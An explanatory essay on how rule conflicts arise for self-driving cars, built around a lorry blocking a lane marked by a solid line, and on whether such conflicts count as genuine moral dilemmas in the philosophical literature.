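# Moral dilemmas of a self-driving car and the conflicting priorities that create them

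## A self-driving car under two sets of rules

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. The car must follow traffic law, much as any other road user must, as well as safety rules added by its manufacturer. It can almost always satisfy both, but occasionally every available manoeuvre breaks a rule. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can ever be in a situation where every option is wrong. Engineers face this problem in practice because the software has to output something.

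### How the car picks a trajectory

Driverless cars already carry passengers in a number of cities, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a reasonably accurate description of how a current system works. The car first senses its surroundings. Lidar measures their three-dimensional shape with laser light, cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speeds and works through rain and fog. The software combines all this with a detailed stored map.

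A lorry that has broken down and a lorry waiting at a red light can produce similar laser scans. Waymo therefore runs a slower model, trained on images and language, alongside the fast one to provide hints about unusual situations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the sensible choice is to take another route or turn round.

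Next the software predicts what the other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A trajectory fixes where the car will be at each moment over the next few seconds, so it includes speed as well as direction. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) specifies each trajectory with three numbers: the speed *v* at the end, the sideways offset *d* from a reference path, and the time *t* the car needs to get there. The car stays in its lane if *d* is zero and ends up in the next lane if *d* is one lane's width.

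Finally the software has to pick one. The textbook method gives every candidate a cost and takes the cheapest. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a cost function that has only two terms:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here *e(i)* is the predicted gap between the car and its desired path at the *i*-th of *N* moments, and *δ* is the steering angle. The first term penalises straying from the path and the second penalises jerky steering. The weights *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how much each penalty counts. If the engineers raise *C*₂, the car steers more gently but drifts more from the path.

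Traffic rules can enter this calculation as constraints or as penalties. A constraint rules out every trajectory that breaks the rule, however well it scores otherwise. A penalty only worsens a trajectory's score, so one that breaks the rule can still be selected if the alternatives score worse. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, describes both. A speed limit or a solid lane marking can serve as a constraint, while a rule that a driver may break under certain conditions is treated as a penalty.

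Some cars don't use an explicit formula like this. In Waymo's system, a learned model proposes trajectories, and a separate layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic law and provides a fallback when a proposal fails. Other developers train a single "end-to-end" network that turns raw images directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says competitors increasingly rely on such networks and calls this risky. His judgment of rivals deserves some skepticism, but it is hard to dispute that engineers will struggle to find where a traffic rule took effect, or failed to, in a network without separate steps.

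Such a car still faces rule conflicts. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes says that a car in an unavoidable collision will behave in some way, whether its developers designed that behaviour or it merely emerged from what they programmed. The same is true of a car facing a blocked lane.

### Who writes the rules

The most obvious authority is the legislator. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) explains that each US state has its own traffic code, though all of them borrow from a model text, the Uniform Vehicle Code. One of the Code's basic duties is to keep "as nearly as practicable entirely within a single lane". International rules now supplement national ones. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According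 to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

The same regulations require each manufacturer to run an audited safety management system over the whole life of the product. Manufacturers are therefore responsible for their own safety practices as well as for obeying the traffic code, and concerns such as liability and reputation give them reason to write rules that go further than the law. Company rules can also simply require compliance with the law, as Ford's corporate policy does. Joint Ford and Stanford research by D'Amato and colleagues grew out of the questions of whether that policy covers automated driving and when, if ever, a driverless car may ethically break a traffic law.

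The third party is the user, who chooses the destination and may care about comfort or haste. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Jiminy Advisor* that people who deal directly with an autonomous system should have a say in some aspects of its moral behaviour, and that no single party should define that behaviour alone. They model the law, the manufacturer and the user as separate sources of rules. Their worked example is a smart speaker that detects signs of a serious danger to society. European data protection law restricts what the speaker may collect, but a rule from the manufacturer calls for collecting data without the user's explicit permission once such a danger appears. The parties wrote their rules separately, without necessarily knowing what the others had written, and did not intend the conflict that arises in this situation.

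### The lorry and the solid line

A self-driving car is driving on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. Ahead, a broken-down lorry fills the car's lane. Traffic law forbids crossing the solid line. The manufacturer's safety rule forbids standing still in a lane open to moving traffic, where another vehicle might hit the car from behind. The oncoming lane is clear, so crossing would not cause a collision. The car can either cross the line or stop behind the lorry.

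| Option | What happens | Solid-line rule (law) | Standing rule (manufacturer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The car stands in the lane for about 180 seconds | Kept | Broken |
| Cross | The car spends about 4 seconds over the line | Broken | Kept |

Each option breaks exactly one rule. The case is illustrative, and its two durations are round numbers, not measurements.

The engineering literature has similar cases, though. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) opens with a lorry unloading furniture and then a car that has stopped just before a roundabout, probably with engine trouble. In both cases, a continuous line runs along one side of the lane and a pavement along the other. Morignot and Nashashibi observe that a human driver would wait for a while, check the opposite lane and drive round, and nobody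 would blame him. A driverless vehicle that follows the rules strictly would stay put, possibly for hours behind the broken-down car. Bogdoll and colleagues call the blocked lane a typical scenario in everyday urban traffic, and built 1,000 versions of it in a driving simulator, each with an object somewhere along an 80-metre stretch. Gerdes and Thornton also simulated it. When they treated both edges of the lane as hard constraints, the car braked to a stop and could not continue.

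In these studies, the main reason to cross the line is to continue the journey. In the lorry case, the reason is a safety rule, which makes the conflict harder to dismiss because nobody can reply that the passengers should simply be patient. Such a rule is plausible. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the stopped car and the obstacle together form a larger obstacle for everyone behind. An article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes an earlier proposal to grade the places where an automated car in difficulty might stop, from an active lane of traffic, through a narrow and then a wide shoulder, to a car park.

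Small changes to the facts or the rules produce four variants of the case:

- In the shoulder variant, a free hard shoulder, the paved strip at the edge of some roads, runs beside the blocked lane.
- In the exception variant, the traffic law itself lets a driver cross a solid line when the lane is blocked.
- In the ordering variant, the car's software contains a statement of which of the two rules prevails.
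- In the bare variant there is no shoulder, no exception and no such statement.

This scenario has real counterparts. The simulated road in Gerdes and Thornton has a shoulder on the right. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows it in certain situations, such as when a lane is blocked. The British Highway Code similarly permits a driver to cross double white lines to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe, according to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021). The ordering variant has a counterpart in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), whose planner ranks "do not cross solid lane line" second and the same rule for dashed lines third.

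### Norms, obligations and orderings

A *norm* is a general rule about what an agent ought to do in a kind of situation. An *obligation* is what a norm requires in a particular case, when its conditions hold and no exception applies. "Do not cross a solid line" is a norm even when no car is on the road. It creates an obligation for a car only when that car is driving beside such a line.

The difference between a norm and an obligation matters because norms can have exceptions. Liao and colleagues give the example of professional confidentiality, a norm that requires professionals to keep a client's secrets unless the client threatens themselves or others. A professional with a dangerous client is still subject to the norm but has no obligation to stay silent. Someone who looked only at the norms would see a conflict between confidentiality and the duty to warn, even though the exception has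 already removed the obligation to keep the secret.

A *norm conflict* exists when two norms apply to the same situation and call for incompatible actions, whether or not the conflict can be resolved. In the lorry case, the two norms do not contradict each other as written, and the car obeys both on an open road. They become incompatible only when the lorry is there. This is one reason a developer cannot find every conflict by comparing the rules alone. A norm conflict need not be what philosophers call a genuine moral dilemma, in which an agent ought to do each of two things, cannot do both, and neither obligation overrides the other.

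A *priority ordering* states which norms prevail over which others. In motion planning, a set of driving rules together with such an ordering is called a rulebook. Suppose the car in the lorry case also has a third norm, which is not to collide with anyone or anything. An ordering is *total* if it ranks every pair of norms, for instance by putting the collision norm above the solid-line norm and the solid-line norm above the standing norm. It is *partial* if it leaves some pairs unranked. A manufacturer might put the collision norm above the other two without ranking those two against each other. That ordering would be enough in most situations, but it would not resolve the lorry case, where the solid-line norm conflicts with the standing norm.

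The norms may also have no ordering. This can happen when they come from different authorities, since each authority can rank its own rules but has no standing to rank the others'. Liao and colleagues chose not to build a fixed ranking of stakeholders into their system because there may be no agreement on one. They compare this to international law, which assumes no ranking among sovereign countries.

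### The contrast with the trolley problem

Public discussion of ethics and driverless cars tends to begin with the trolley problem, which comes from a 1967 thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track where five people are working or onto one where a single person is. In the version for cars, the car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into oncoming traffic. These dilemmas involve a choice between potential victims, whereas in the lorry case the instructions of two authorities conflict and neither option involves a collision. D'Amato and colleagues draw a related distinction between conflicts of the traffic code with the care a driver owes to another road user, and conflicts among the duties owed to several road users. Trolley cases are of the second kind. Gerdes and Thornton judge the more benign conflicts to be significantly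 more common.

The contrast has a limit. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that driverless cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic too, and that simple heuristics such as braking do not avoid the ethical questions this raises. In the lorry case, too, standing for 180 seconds puts some risk on whoever comes up behind the car, while spending 4 seconds over the line puts some on whoever might appear from the other direction.

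## What makes a conflict a genuine moral dilemma

Philosophers use the term "moral dilemma" more strictly than most people do, to mean a situation in which the agent does something wrong whichever option they take. A choice can be hard, or even heartbreaking, without being a dilemma in this sense. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that no sound moral theory allows genuine dilemmas. Philosophers have seriously challenged that assumption only in the last sixty years or so.

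### The four conditions

The standard definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets it out, has four conditions:

1. The agent has an obligation to do each of two things.
2. The agent can do each of them.
3. The agent cannot do both.
4. Neither obligation overrides the other.

The fourth condition separates dilemmas from ordinary conflicts, and a case from Plato's *Republic* shows why the definition needs it. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend, who has since gone out of his mind and wants it back. The borrower ought to return it and ought to protect people from harm, but he cannot do both now. Hardly anyone thinks he faces a dilemma, because preventing harm clearly matters more and he can return the weapon later. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example from the Second World War, a student wants to join the Free French and fight the Germans, who killed his brother,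 but he is also his mother's one consolation in life. Neither his duty to fight nor his duty to his mother obviously outweighs the other.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If another lorry also blocked the oncoming lane, the self-driving car could not leave its lane at all. It would break the manufacturer's standing rule, but only in the way a car with a dead engine does, and the solid line would not be the reason.

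Whether a car can have obligations is a separate question. If we assume that both norms bind the car, or whoever is responsible for it, we can apply the definition to the four variants of the lorry case, with the following results.

| Variant | Two obligations? | Can the car meet each? | Is meeting both impossible? | Does neither override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | Yes | Yes | No, it can stop on the shoulder | – |
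| Exception | No, the law permits crossing | – | – | – |
| Ordering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the ordering is right |
| Bare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |

In the exception variant, the solid-line norm creates no obligation here, so the car only has to get out of the lane. The philosopher Alan Donagan thought moral rules in general work like this. On his view, they hold absolutely, and what look like exceptions are unstated conditions in the rules. If he was right, many apparent conflicts would disappear once we stated the rules in full.

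The proviso in the ordering variant matters because an ordering in the car's software records what its developers decided, and they may have decided badly. The bare variant has the opposite problem, because one norm may prevail even if nobody has written down which. Plato's borrower, for example, can see without a written ranking that he should keep the weapon. A missing ranking in the software is therefore weak evidence of a genuine dilemma.

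Some philosophers apply a stricter standard. According to Sayre-McCord's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013), an agent faces a genuine dilemma only if every option would be an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to save a life may owe an apology, but has done nothing wrong in this sense. By that standard, the bare variant is a dilemma only if somebody would deserve blame equally for crossing the line and for waiting behind the lorry, which is a demanding condition for a conflict over a traffic rule.

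### Kinds of dilemma

A genuine moral dilemma must be an ontological conflict, in which neither of two obligations prevails and further knowledge would not help. In an epistemic conflict, the agent is stuck only because they don't know which obligation prevails. Everyone agrees that epistemic conflicts exist.

It is often unclear which kind a case is. Some readers of Sartre think the student just cannot tell how useful he would be as a soldier. On their view, he should enlist if he knew he would make a difference, and stay at home if he knew he would make almost none. Others think the duties are equally weighty and that knowing this would not resolve the conflict. The lorry case also involves ignorance, because the software cannot tell whether the lorry will move off in ten seconds or whether a fast driver is about to come round the bend behind.

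Conflicts also differ in how they arise. A person who knowingly makes two incompatible promises creates their own conflict, whereas Sartre's student faced one because of his circumstances. Thomas Aquinas drew this distinction, and denied only that circumstances can put an innocent person in such a position. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts that arise through no fault of the agent, because a self-imposed conflict is no reason to think morality itself incoherent. Other opponents of dilemmas, such as Thomas Hill, hold that morality must provide even guilty people with guidance on what to do next. With a car, the fault may lie with the people who wrote its rules. A manufacturer that adopts the standing rule knowing it will conflict with solid lines is in much the same position as the person who made two incompatible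 promises.

A third distinction concerns what the norms demand. In an obligation dilemma, more than one available action is obligatory. In a prohibition dilemma, every action is forbidden. The lorry case, if it is a dilemma, is a prohibition dilemma, since both of the car's options are forbidden. Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, may exclude obligation dilemmas while leaving prohibition dilemmas possible. The distinction also affects a popular response to dilemmas, that an agent with two equally strong obligations only has to fulfil one of them. This sounds natural for a donor who can afford to support one of several good charities, but less natural for someone whose two options are both forbidden.

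The source of each norm can also matter. The split between traffic law and a manufacturer's own rules resembles the distinction moral philosophers draw between general obligations, which people have simply as moral agents, and role-related obligations, which come with a job or position. A defence lawyer who learns from a client where a body is may have a general obligation to tell the family and a professional obligation to stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is implausible that one type of obligation always overrides the other, because each seems stronger in some cases.

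### The argument that dilemmas are impossible

Sayre-McCord points out that "I ought to break the promise" is not the negation of "I ought to keep the promise", so Ross was too quick to conclude that both could not be true. The negation is "it is not the case that I ought to keep the promise". Likewise, it can be possible for someone to leave a room and also possible for them not to leave it.

Opponents of dilemmas therefore need extra premises to reach a contradiction. The usual version of the argument goes back to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, a collection that includes his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". Applied to the lorry case, it runs like this:

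1. The car ought to keep off the solid line.
2. The car ought to get out of the lane.
3. The car cannot do both.
4. If an agent ought to do one thing and ought to do another, the agent ought to do both. (This is the *agglomeration* principle.)
5. So the car ought to keep off the line and get out of the lane. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
6. If an agent ought to do something, the agent can do it. (In the usual slogan, "ought" implies "can".)
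7. So it is not the case that the car ought to keep off the line and get out of the lane. (From 3 and 6.)

Steps 5 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the premises is false. Step 3 is just a fact about the road. That leaves the two obligations, agglomeration, and the principle that "ought" implies "can", and philosophers have rejected each of them.

E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected step 6 because they took dilemmas to prove that people can have obligations they are unable to meet. Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected step 4 instead. In their view, the agent ought to do each of the two things, but it does not follow that the agent ought to do both together. Williams notes that many similar notions don't combine in this way. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. It may be prudent to do either of two things but foolish to do both.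 Williams admits that these comparisons don't disprove agglomeration for "ought". He claims only that the principle is not self-evident, and that philosophers should drop it if they can describe moral thinking more realistically without it.

Dropping agglomeration altogether would rule out ordinary inferences too. If a driver ought to slow down and ought to signal, it surely follows that the driver ought to do both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen agrees with Williams about the nature of moral conflict but finds his solution too crude for this sort of reason. Beirlaen makes agglomeration conditional on "ought" implies "can", so that two obligations combine only where the agent can meet both. This seems the better repair, because it blocks step 5 in the lorry case but keeps the inference about slowing and signalling.

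Earl Conee, Michael Zimmerman and McConnell keep both principles and conclude that steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true when step 3 is. Either one obligation overrides the other, or the agent is required only to do one of the two. Conee wrote that a conflict between two absolute obligations "is absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". John Holbo proposed a compromise in which the principles hold only in ideal worlds and serve in the real world as advice to look for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

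Defenders of moral dilemmas need a better reason to reject a principle than that it rules dilemmas out, and opponents need to do more than insist on it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has done the most to find independent reasons for doubting these principles. A second argument against dilemmas gets less attention but is harder to escape. Its premises are that no action is both required and forbidden, and that an agent who ought to do something also ought to do whatever this unavoidably involves. The car ought to keep off the line, which unavoidably involves standing in the lane, so it ought to stand in the lane. But the manufacturer's rule forbids standing there, so the same action is both required and forbidden.

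Most defenders of dilemmas respond by denying that an obligation to do something is also an obligation to do whatever that involves. This is fairly plausible in the lorry case. The solid-line rule requires drivers to keep off the line, and it would be odd to read it as a command to wait behind broken-down lorries. Williams raises the related worry that deriving one "ought" from another in this way makes the conflict look like a logical one and hides its real source, which is that the world happens to prevent the agent from doing both things.

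### Moral residue

Williams believes that both obligations can survive a conflict, mainly because of how people respond after they have chosen. He approaches the question by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire.

Williams thinks that obligations, like desires and unlike beliefs, can persist after a person discovers that they conflict and chooses between them. Suppose a man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and is a Conservative. If he learns that no minister appointed then was a Conservative, at least one of these beliefs weakens, and he gives up whichever he decides is false. But a thirsty man who is comfortable in his chair may realise that he cannot both have a drink and stay where he is, and still want both. If he stays, he may regret missing the drink. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon kills his daughter so that the Greek expedition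 against Troy can go ahead. Even if he believes that he acted for the best, he may lie awake at night, and Williams's point is that he does so because he is certain of what he has done, not because he doubts it. Philosophers call what remains after such a choice *moral residue*, which includes feelings such as guilt and practical debts such as an apology or compensation.

The argument from residue to dilemmas takes several more steps. The agent feels guilt or remorse after choosing, and the feeling is appropriate. It would have been just as appropriate had the agent chosen the other way. But guilt and remorse are appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so the agent does wrong either way.

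McConnell and Conee object that this argument assumes its conclusion. Remorse involves believing that one has done wrong, but regret does not. A person can reasonably regret any loss, even one they could not have prevented. Edmund Santurri gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. The medic will intensely regret the pain but has no reason to think the amputation was wrong. Everyone can agree that Agamemnon should feel terrible, but anyone who insists that he should feel remorse, and not just extreme regret, has already assumed that he did wrong.

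Williams had partly anticipated this objection. A man who breaks a promise for good reasons may regret having broken it, and he would have nothing to regret if he did not take promises seriously as a moral matter. His regret shows that the promise still counted for something, but not that breaking it was wrong. Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, similarly argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

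Other critics deny that guilt and apologies are appropriate only after wrongdoing. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda and then encourages Belinda, as any decent coach would. In an example from McConnell's entry on dilemmas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill is driving carefully, within the speed limit and with the right of way, when a seven-year-old boy on a sledge skids under his car and dies. Bill is not at fault, but he feels something very like guilt, and most people would think less of him if he calmly announced that he had nothing to apologise for.

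The argument from residue is therefore weaker than it first appears, especially in the lorry case. If the car waits and another vehicle hits it from behind, the manufacturer may owe the people in that vehicle an explanation or compensation. If it crosses and an oncoming driver has to brake hard, the manufacturer may owe that driver something too. These obligations can arise even when the car took the better option.

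McConnell adds his own argument from how people behave. Sartre's student asked for advice. If he had been in a genuine dilemma, an honest adviser could only have told him that he ought to do both things, which he already knew. People in his position also wonder afterwards whether they did the right thing, and in a genuine dilemma the answer would obviously be no. A defender of genuine dilemmas can reply that it makes sense to ask because nobody can tell a genuine dilemma from an apparent one at the time. McConnell answers that if nobody can ever identify a genuine dilemma, nobody has grounds to believe that any exist.

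A better reply draws on the distinction in Williams's essay between the "ought" in a moral principle and the "ought" in the practical question "what ought I to do?". A friend might answer the practical question by telling the student to go to the pictures and forget about morality for the evening, which would be bad advice but still an answer. The student can therefore look for a practical decision while both moral obligations remain in force. Similarly, a self-driving car's planner always resolves the practical question by selecting a trajectory, but that selection does not show that the rule the car broke had stopped applying.

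### Consistent rules that still conflict

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a set of rules can lead to a dilemma without being faulty. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. Rules that conflict in the actual world can therefore still be consistent.

By this definition, the two rules in the lorry case are consistent. They conflict only because a lorry broke down in an awkward place. If nothing ever blocked a lane, every car could keep off solid lines and avoid standing in traffic. Williams mentions a man whose principles are inconsistent, because he thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting. No change in the world would let him satisfy both principles, so they need correcting.

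Marcus thought that consistent principles could still produce real conflicts. Greenspan (1983) describes Marcus's view with the example of a doctor who has two patients equally in need of attention and can save only one. The doctor ought to save each of them, and the difficulty is more than uncertainty about which to save. Marcus concluded from such cases that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that their obligations conflict less often. On the road, this would favour building hard shoulders and removing broken-down vehicles quickly.

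Marcus's definition is convincing as an account of consistency, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Defence lawyers must keep their clients' confidences and be candid with the court, but these duties conflict when a client commits perjury. It helps them little to know that the duties would be compatible in a world without perjury. The deeper complaint about dilemmas is that a moral theory ought to guide action. A theory that is consistent in Marcus's sense can still fail to do so, either by recommending two incompatible actions or by recommending nothing, which Hill calls a "gap".

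Sayre-McCord turns a similar complaint into a moral argument. It is unfair to demand the impossible of people and then condemn them for failing. Any theory that allows dilemmas and counts such demands as unfair can be revised into a fairer one. The revised theory differs only where the original requires both A and B and the agent cannot do both. In those cases, it requires only that the agent do A or B. The revised theory is better by the original's own standards, and Sayre-McCord concludes that this gives us grounds for denying that there are any genuine dilemmas.

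Sayre-McCord considers an obvious objection, that a theory may describe a better morality without describing morality any more accurately. If two people work out what their country's laws are, and then agree that other laws would be fairer, they have not found a mistake in their account of the existing ones. He accepts this for law but thinks morality is different, because finding out which principles deserve our allegiance is part of finding out what morality requires. That last claim is open to doubt, but his concession about law matters for self-driving cars, because legislators and manufacturers write the cars' rules. The unfairness of demanding the impossible gives them a good reason to amend those rules. Until they do, the car still has two rules it cannot obey together.

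### Ross's pro tanto duties

Most conflicts of duty are far from being dilemmas, and *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930) gives the best-known account of why. Ross held that there are several basic kinds of duty, none of which reduces to the others. His list, which he did not regard as complete, includes keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, and showing gratitude. He called these *prima facie* duties. Many philosophers now prefer the term *pro tanto*, because "prima facie" suggests a duty that only seems to exist at first sight, whereas Ross meant a real reason for an act, though one that other reasons can outweigh.

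On this account, an agent facing a conflict considers all the pro tanto duties that bear on the situation and judges which is weightiest. The weightiest is the agent's actual duty. Suppose someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes across an accident victim on the way. The promise still matters, but helping the victim plainly outweighs it, so the person's actual duty is to help, and they should make it up to the friend later.

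Ross did not give the kinds of duty a fixed ranking. Preventing harm usually outweighs keeping a promise, but a very important promise can outweigh a slight harm. Most other pairs of duties are similar, so each situation needs its own judgement. In the lorry case, standing for 180 seconds on an empty, straight road in daylight exposes other people to little risk, and obeying the line might well be the weightier duty. Just after a blind bend in fog, standing for the same 180 seconds could be much more dangerous than spending 4 seconds over the line. A rule that the solid line always prevails would not allow for this difference. But Ross offers no formula for the weighing, which makes his view awkward to program.

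Ross believed that actual duties never conflict, so his theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. McConnell, who also rejects dilemmas, observes that the distinction between prima facie and actual duties presupposes a solution to the problem and does not supply one. The distinction shows how a conflict ends when one duty is weightier, but not that one duty always is. Williams criticizes the theory for a different reason. He finds it obscure how an outweighed duty can still leave something owed if only the weightier duty really binds the agent.

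### Equal, incomparable or unknown

When neither obligation seems to override the other, the two may be equal or incomparable, or one may outweigh the other without anybody knowing which.

Two obligations are most clearly equal when they come from the same rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will die, and that both will die if she refuses. Her obligations to the two children are equally strong, and ranking moral rules can't settle the choice because both obligations come from the same rule. People who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist usually say that Sophie is only required to save one child or the other, since that is the best she can do. Similarly, few people would accuse a rescuer of wrongdoing for saving only one of two drowning strangers when it was impossible to save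 both.

Two options are incomparable if neither ranks above the other and they are not equal. Sayre-McCord reports that many philosophers have found dilemmas plausible because of incomparability. Duties to family, country and oneself seem to have different sources, and there may be no common scale for weighing them. The Rodopi book *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the argument from incommensurable values at length and rejects it. According to its abstract, dilemmas do have right answers, but acting on them typically involves a moral loss that nothing adequately makes up for.

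To tell equality from incomparability, philosophers use a *small-improvement test*, which Joseph Raz made well known in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Take two options, A and B, neither of which seems better. Now improve A slightly and call the result A⁺. If A and B were exactly equal, the improvement has to tip the balance:

$$\text{if } A \sim B \text{ and } A^{+} \succ A, \text{ then } A^{+} \succ B$$

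Here ∼ means "is exactly as good as" and ≻ means "is better than". If A⁺ is still no better than B, then A and B were not equal. For example, someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music would not normally decide that law is better just because the law firm raised its offer by ten pounds a year. This suggests that the two careers were never equal.

In the lorry case, the car can cross the line (A) or wait (B). Suppose the lorry is slightly shorter than expected, so the car needs only 3.9 seconds over the line instead of 4. If the options were equal before, the car should now cross. If a tenth of a second seems to make no difference to which option is right, the options were not equal.

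A planner that adds up penalties can never produce the second result. Suppose its engineers assign a penalty of 1 unit for each second of standing in the lane and 45 units for each second over the line. Waiting for 180 seconds then adds 180 units, and crossing for 4 seconds adds 4 × 45 = 180 units, so the options tie. If crossing takes 3.9 seconds, its penalty falls to 175.5 units and the planner crosses. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single total penalty makes every pair of options comparable, whether or not the underlying obligations are. To represent incomparable norms, engineers need something like a partial ordering.

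An important weakness of the test is that ignorance can look just like incomparability. Someone who cannot tell which of two sealed parcels of roughly equal weight is heavier will probably still be unable to tell after adding a coin to one, even though one parcel is definitely heavier.

| Relation between the options | After a slight improvement to one |
|---|---|
| Equal | The improved option is better |
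| Incomparable | Neither need be better |
| Unknown | One may well be better, but the agent may still be unable to tell which |

The difficulty in the bare variant probably comes more from ignorance than from incomparability. Both rules serve partly to prevent collisions, so the two options can be compared at least on collision risk. An engineer could do this with good enough data on how often vehicles hit a stationary car from behind and how often an oncoming vehicle appears during a 4-second crossing. The value of obeying the law as such is harder to measure in terms of collision risk. Someone who thinks this value cannot be weighed against crash risk will see some incomparability in the lorry case even with complete data.

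## Whether a machine can face a moral dilemma

The lorry case fits the definition of a dilemma only if both rules create moral obligations and someone or something has those obligations. Both conditions are open to doubt, because a company's safety rule may have no moral force and a car may not be the kind of thing that can have obligations.

### What makes a driving rule morally binding

A manufacturer can tell its engineers what to build because they have agreed to work for it, but the car and the people in other vehicles have made no such agreement. People outside the company therefore have no moral reason to care about the standing rule just because the company issued it. Any moral force the rule has comes from its purpose of preventing injuries to people who might run into a stationary car.

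Some company rules have no such purpose. D'Amato and colleagues describe a planner that draws three envelopes around the car. Road users inside the outermost envelope may force the car to brake or steer uncomfortably, and engineers can set this envelope to suit the brand's driving style. The middle one marks the minimum distance the car must keep from others, and the innermost one marks a collision, with some allowance for sensor error. All three are limits in the same software, but breaching only the comfort limit wrongs nobody.

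Even a rule with a moral purpose can be stricter than morality requires. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, prescribes a following distance considerably greater than the legal duty of care requires, because its designers wanted to guarantee that no collision occurs. A car that follows more closely breaks the rule but doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. The standing rule against stopping in open lanes may also be stricter than morality requires, since it applies however small the danger. But if the manufacturer has promised regulators or passengers that its cars will follow that rule, breaking it also breaks a promise.

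Traffic law has several moral reasons behind it. One is predictability, since oncoming drivers count on others to stay behind a solid line. Another is fairness. D'Amato and colleagues describe the traffic code as part of a social contract built on reciprocal responsibilities, and a driver who crosses the line whenever it suits them takes advantage of everyone else's restraint.

A third possible reason to respect the solid line, even when nobody is coming, is the authority of law itself. This reason is controversial. Many people doubt that a driver at a red light on a deserted road has any moral duty to wait. The case for obedience is somewhat stronger for driverless cars. D'Amato and colleagues point out that if such cars reliably comply, legislators can change how they behave by changing the law, whereas human drivers may ignore the new rule. Gerdes similarly told Stanford HAI that obeying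 traffic law is the mechanism for holding these cars accountable to humans.

If either rule had no moral reason behind it, the lorry case would be only a clash of instructions. Suppose the company adopted the standing rule because videos of stranded cars are bad publicity. The car would then have a moral reason to stay behind the line and a commercial reason to cross it, which is not a moral dilemma. Or suppose a road crew painted a solid line by mistake instead of a dashed one, and every local driver knew. There would then be little reason to obey the line except the authority of law, and someone who gives that authority no moral weight would see no dilemma either. In the case as described, both rules help to protect people, so a dilemma remains possible.

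### Four kinds of ethical agent

*Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, by the philosopher James Moor (2007), distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. The last column applies them to cars.

| Kind of agent | What distinguishes it | Moor's example | A matching car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact | Its actions help or harm people | A watch that encourages its owner to be on time | Any car |
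| Implicit | Its design has ethical considerations, usually safety, built in | A cash machine that checks the balance before paying out | One that treats the solid line as a fixed limit |
| Explicit | It applies general principles to varied situations and works out a resolution when they conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories | One that compares the two rules and the reasons for them |
| Full | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | None |

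Moor accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree, and driving software supports this. A planner that adds up penalties for crossing and for standing compares the two rules, but it would do the same arithmetic if the penalties stood for fuel and tyre wear. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a more explicit design, in which a software agent has a ranked list of principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property, and selects the least unethical action. But the agent relies on other components to identify which actions conflict with which principles, and that is often the difficult part.

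A car that treats the line as a fixed limit stops behind the lorry, and nothing in its software represents a conflict. An explicit agent would at least represent one. Moor thinks such a machine could do ethics without consciousness or free will, much as a chess program plays well without either.

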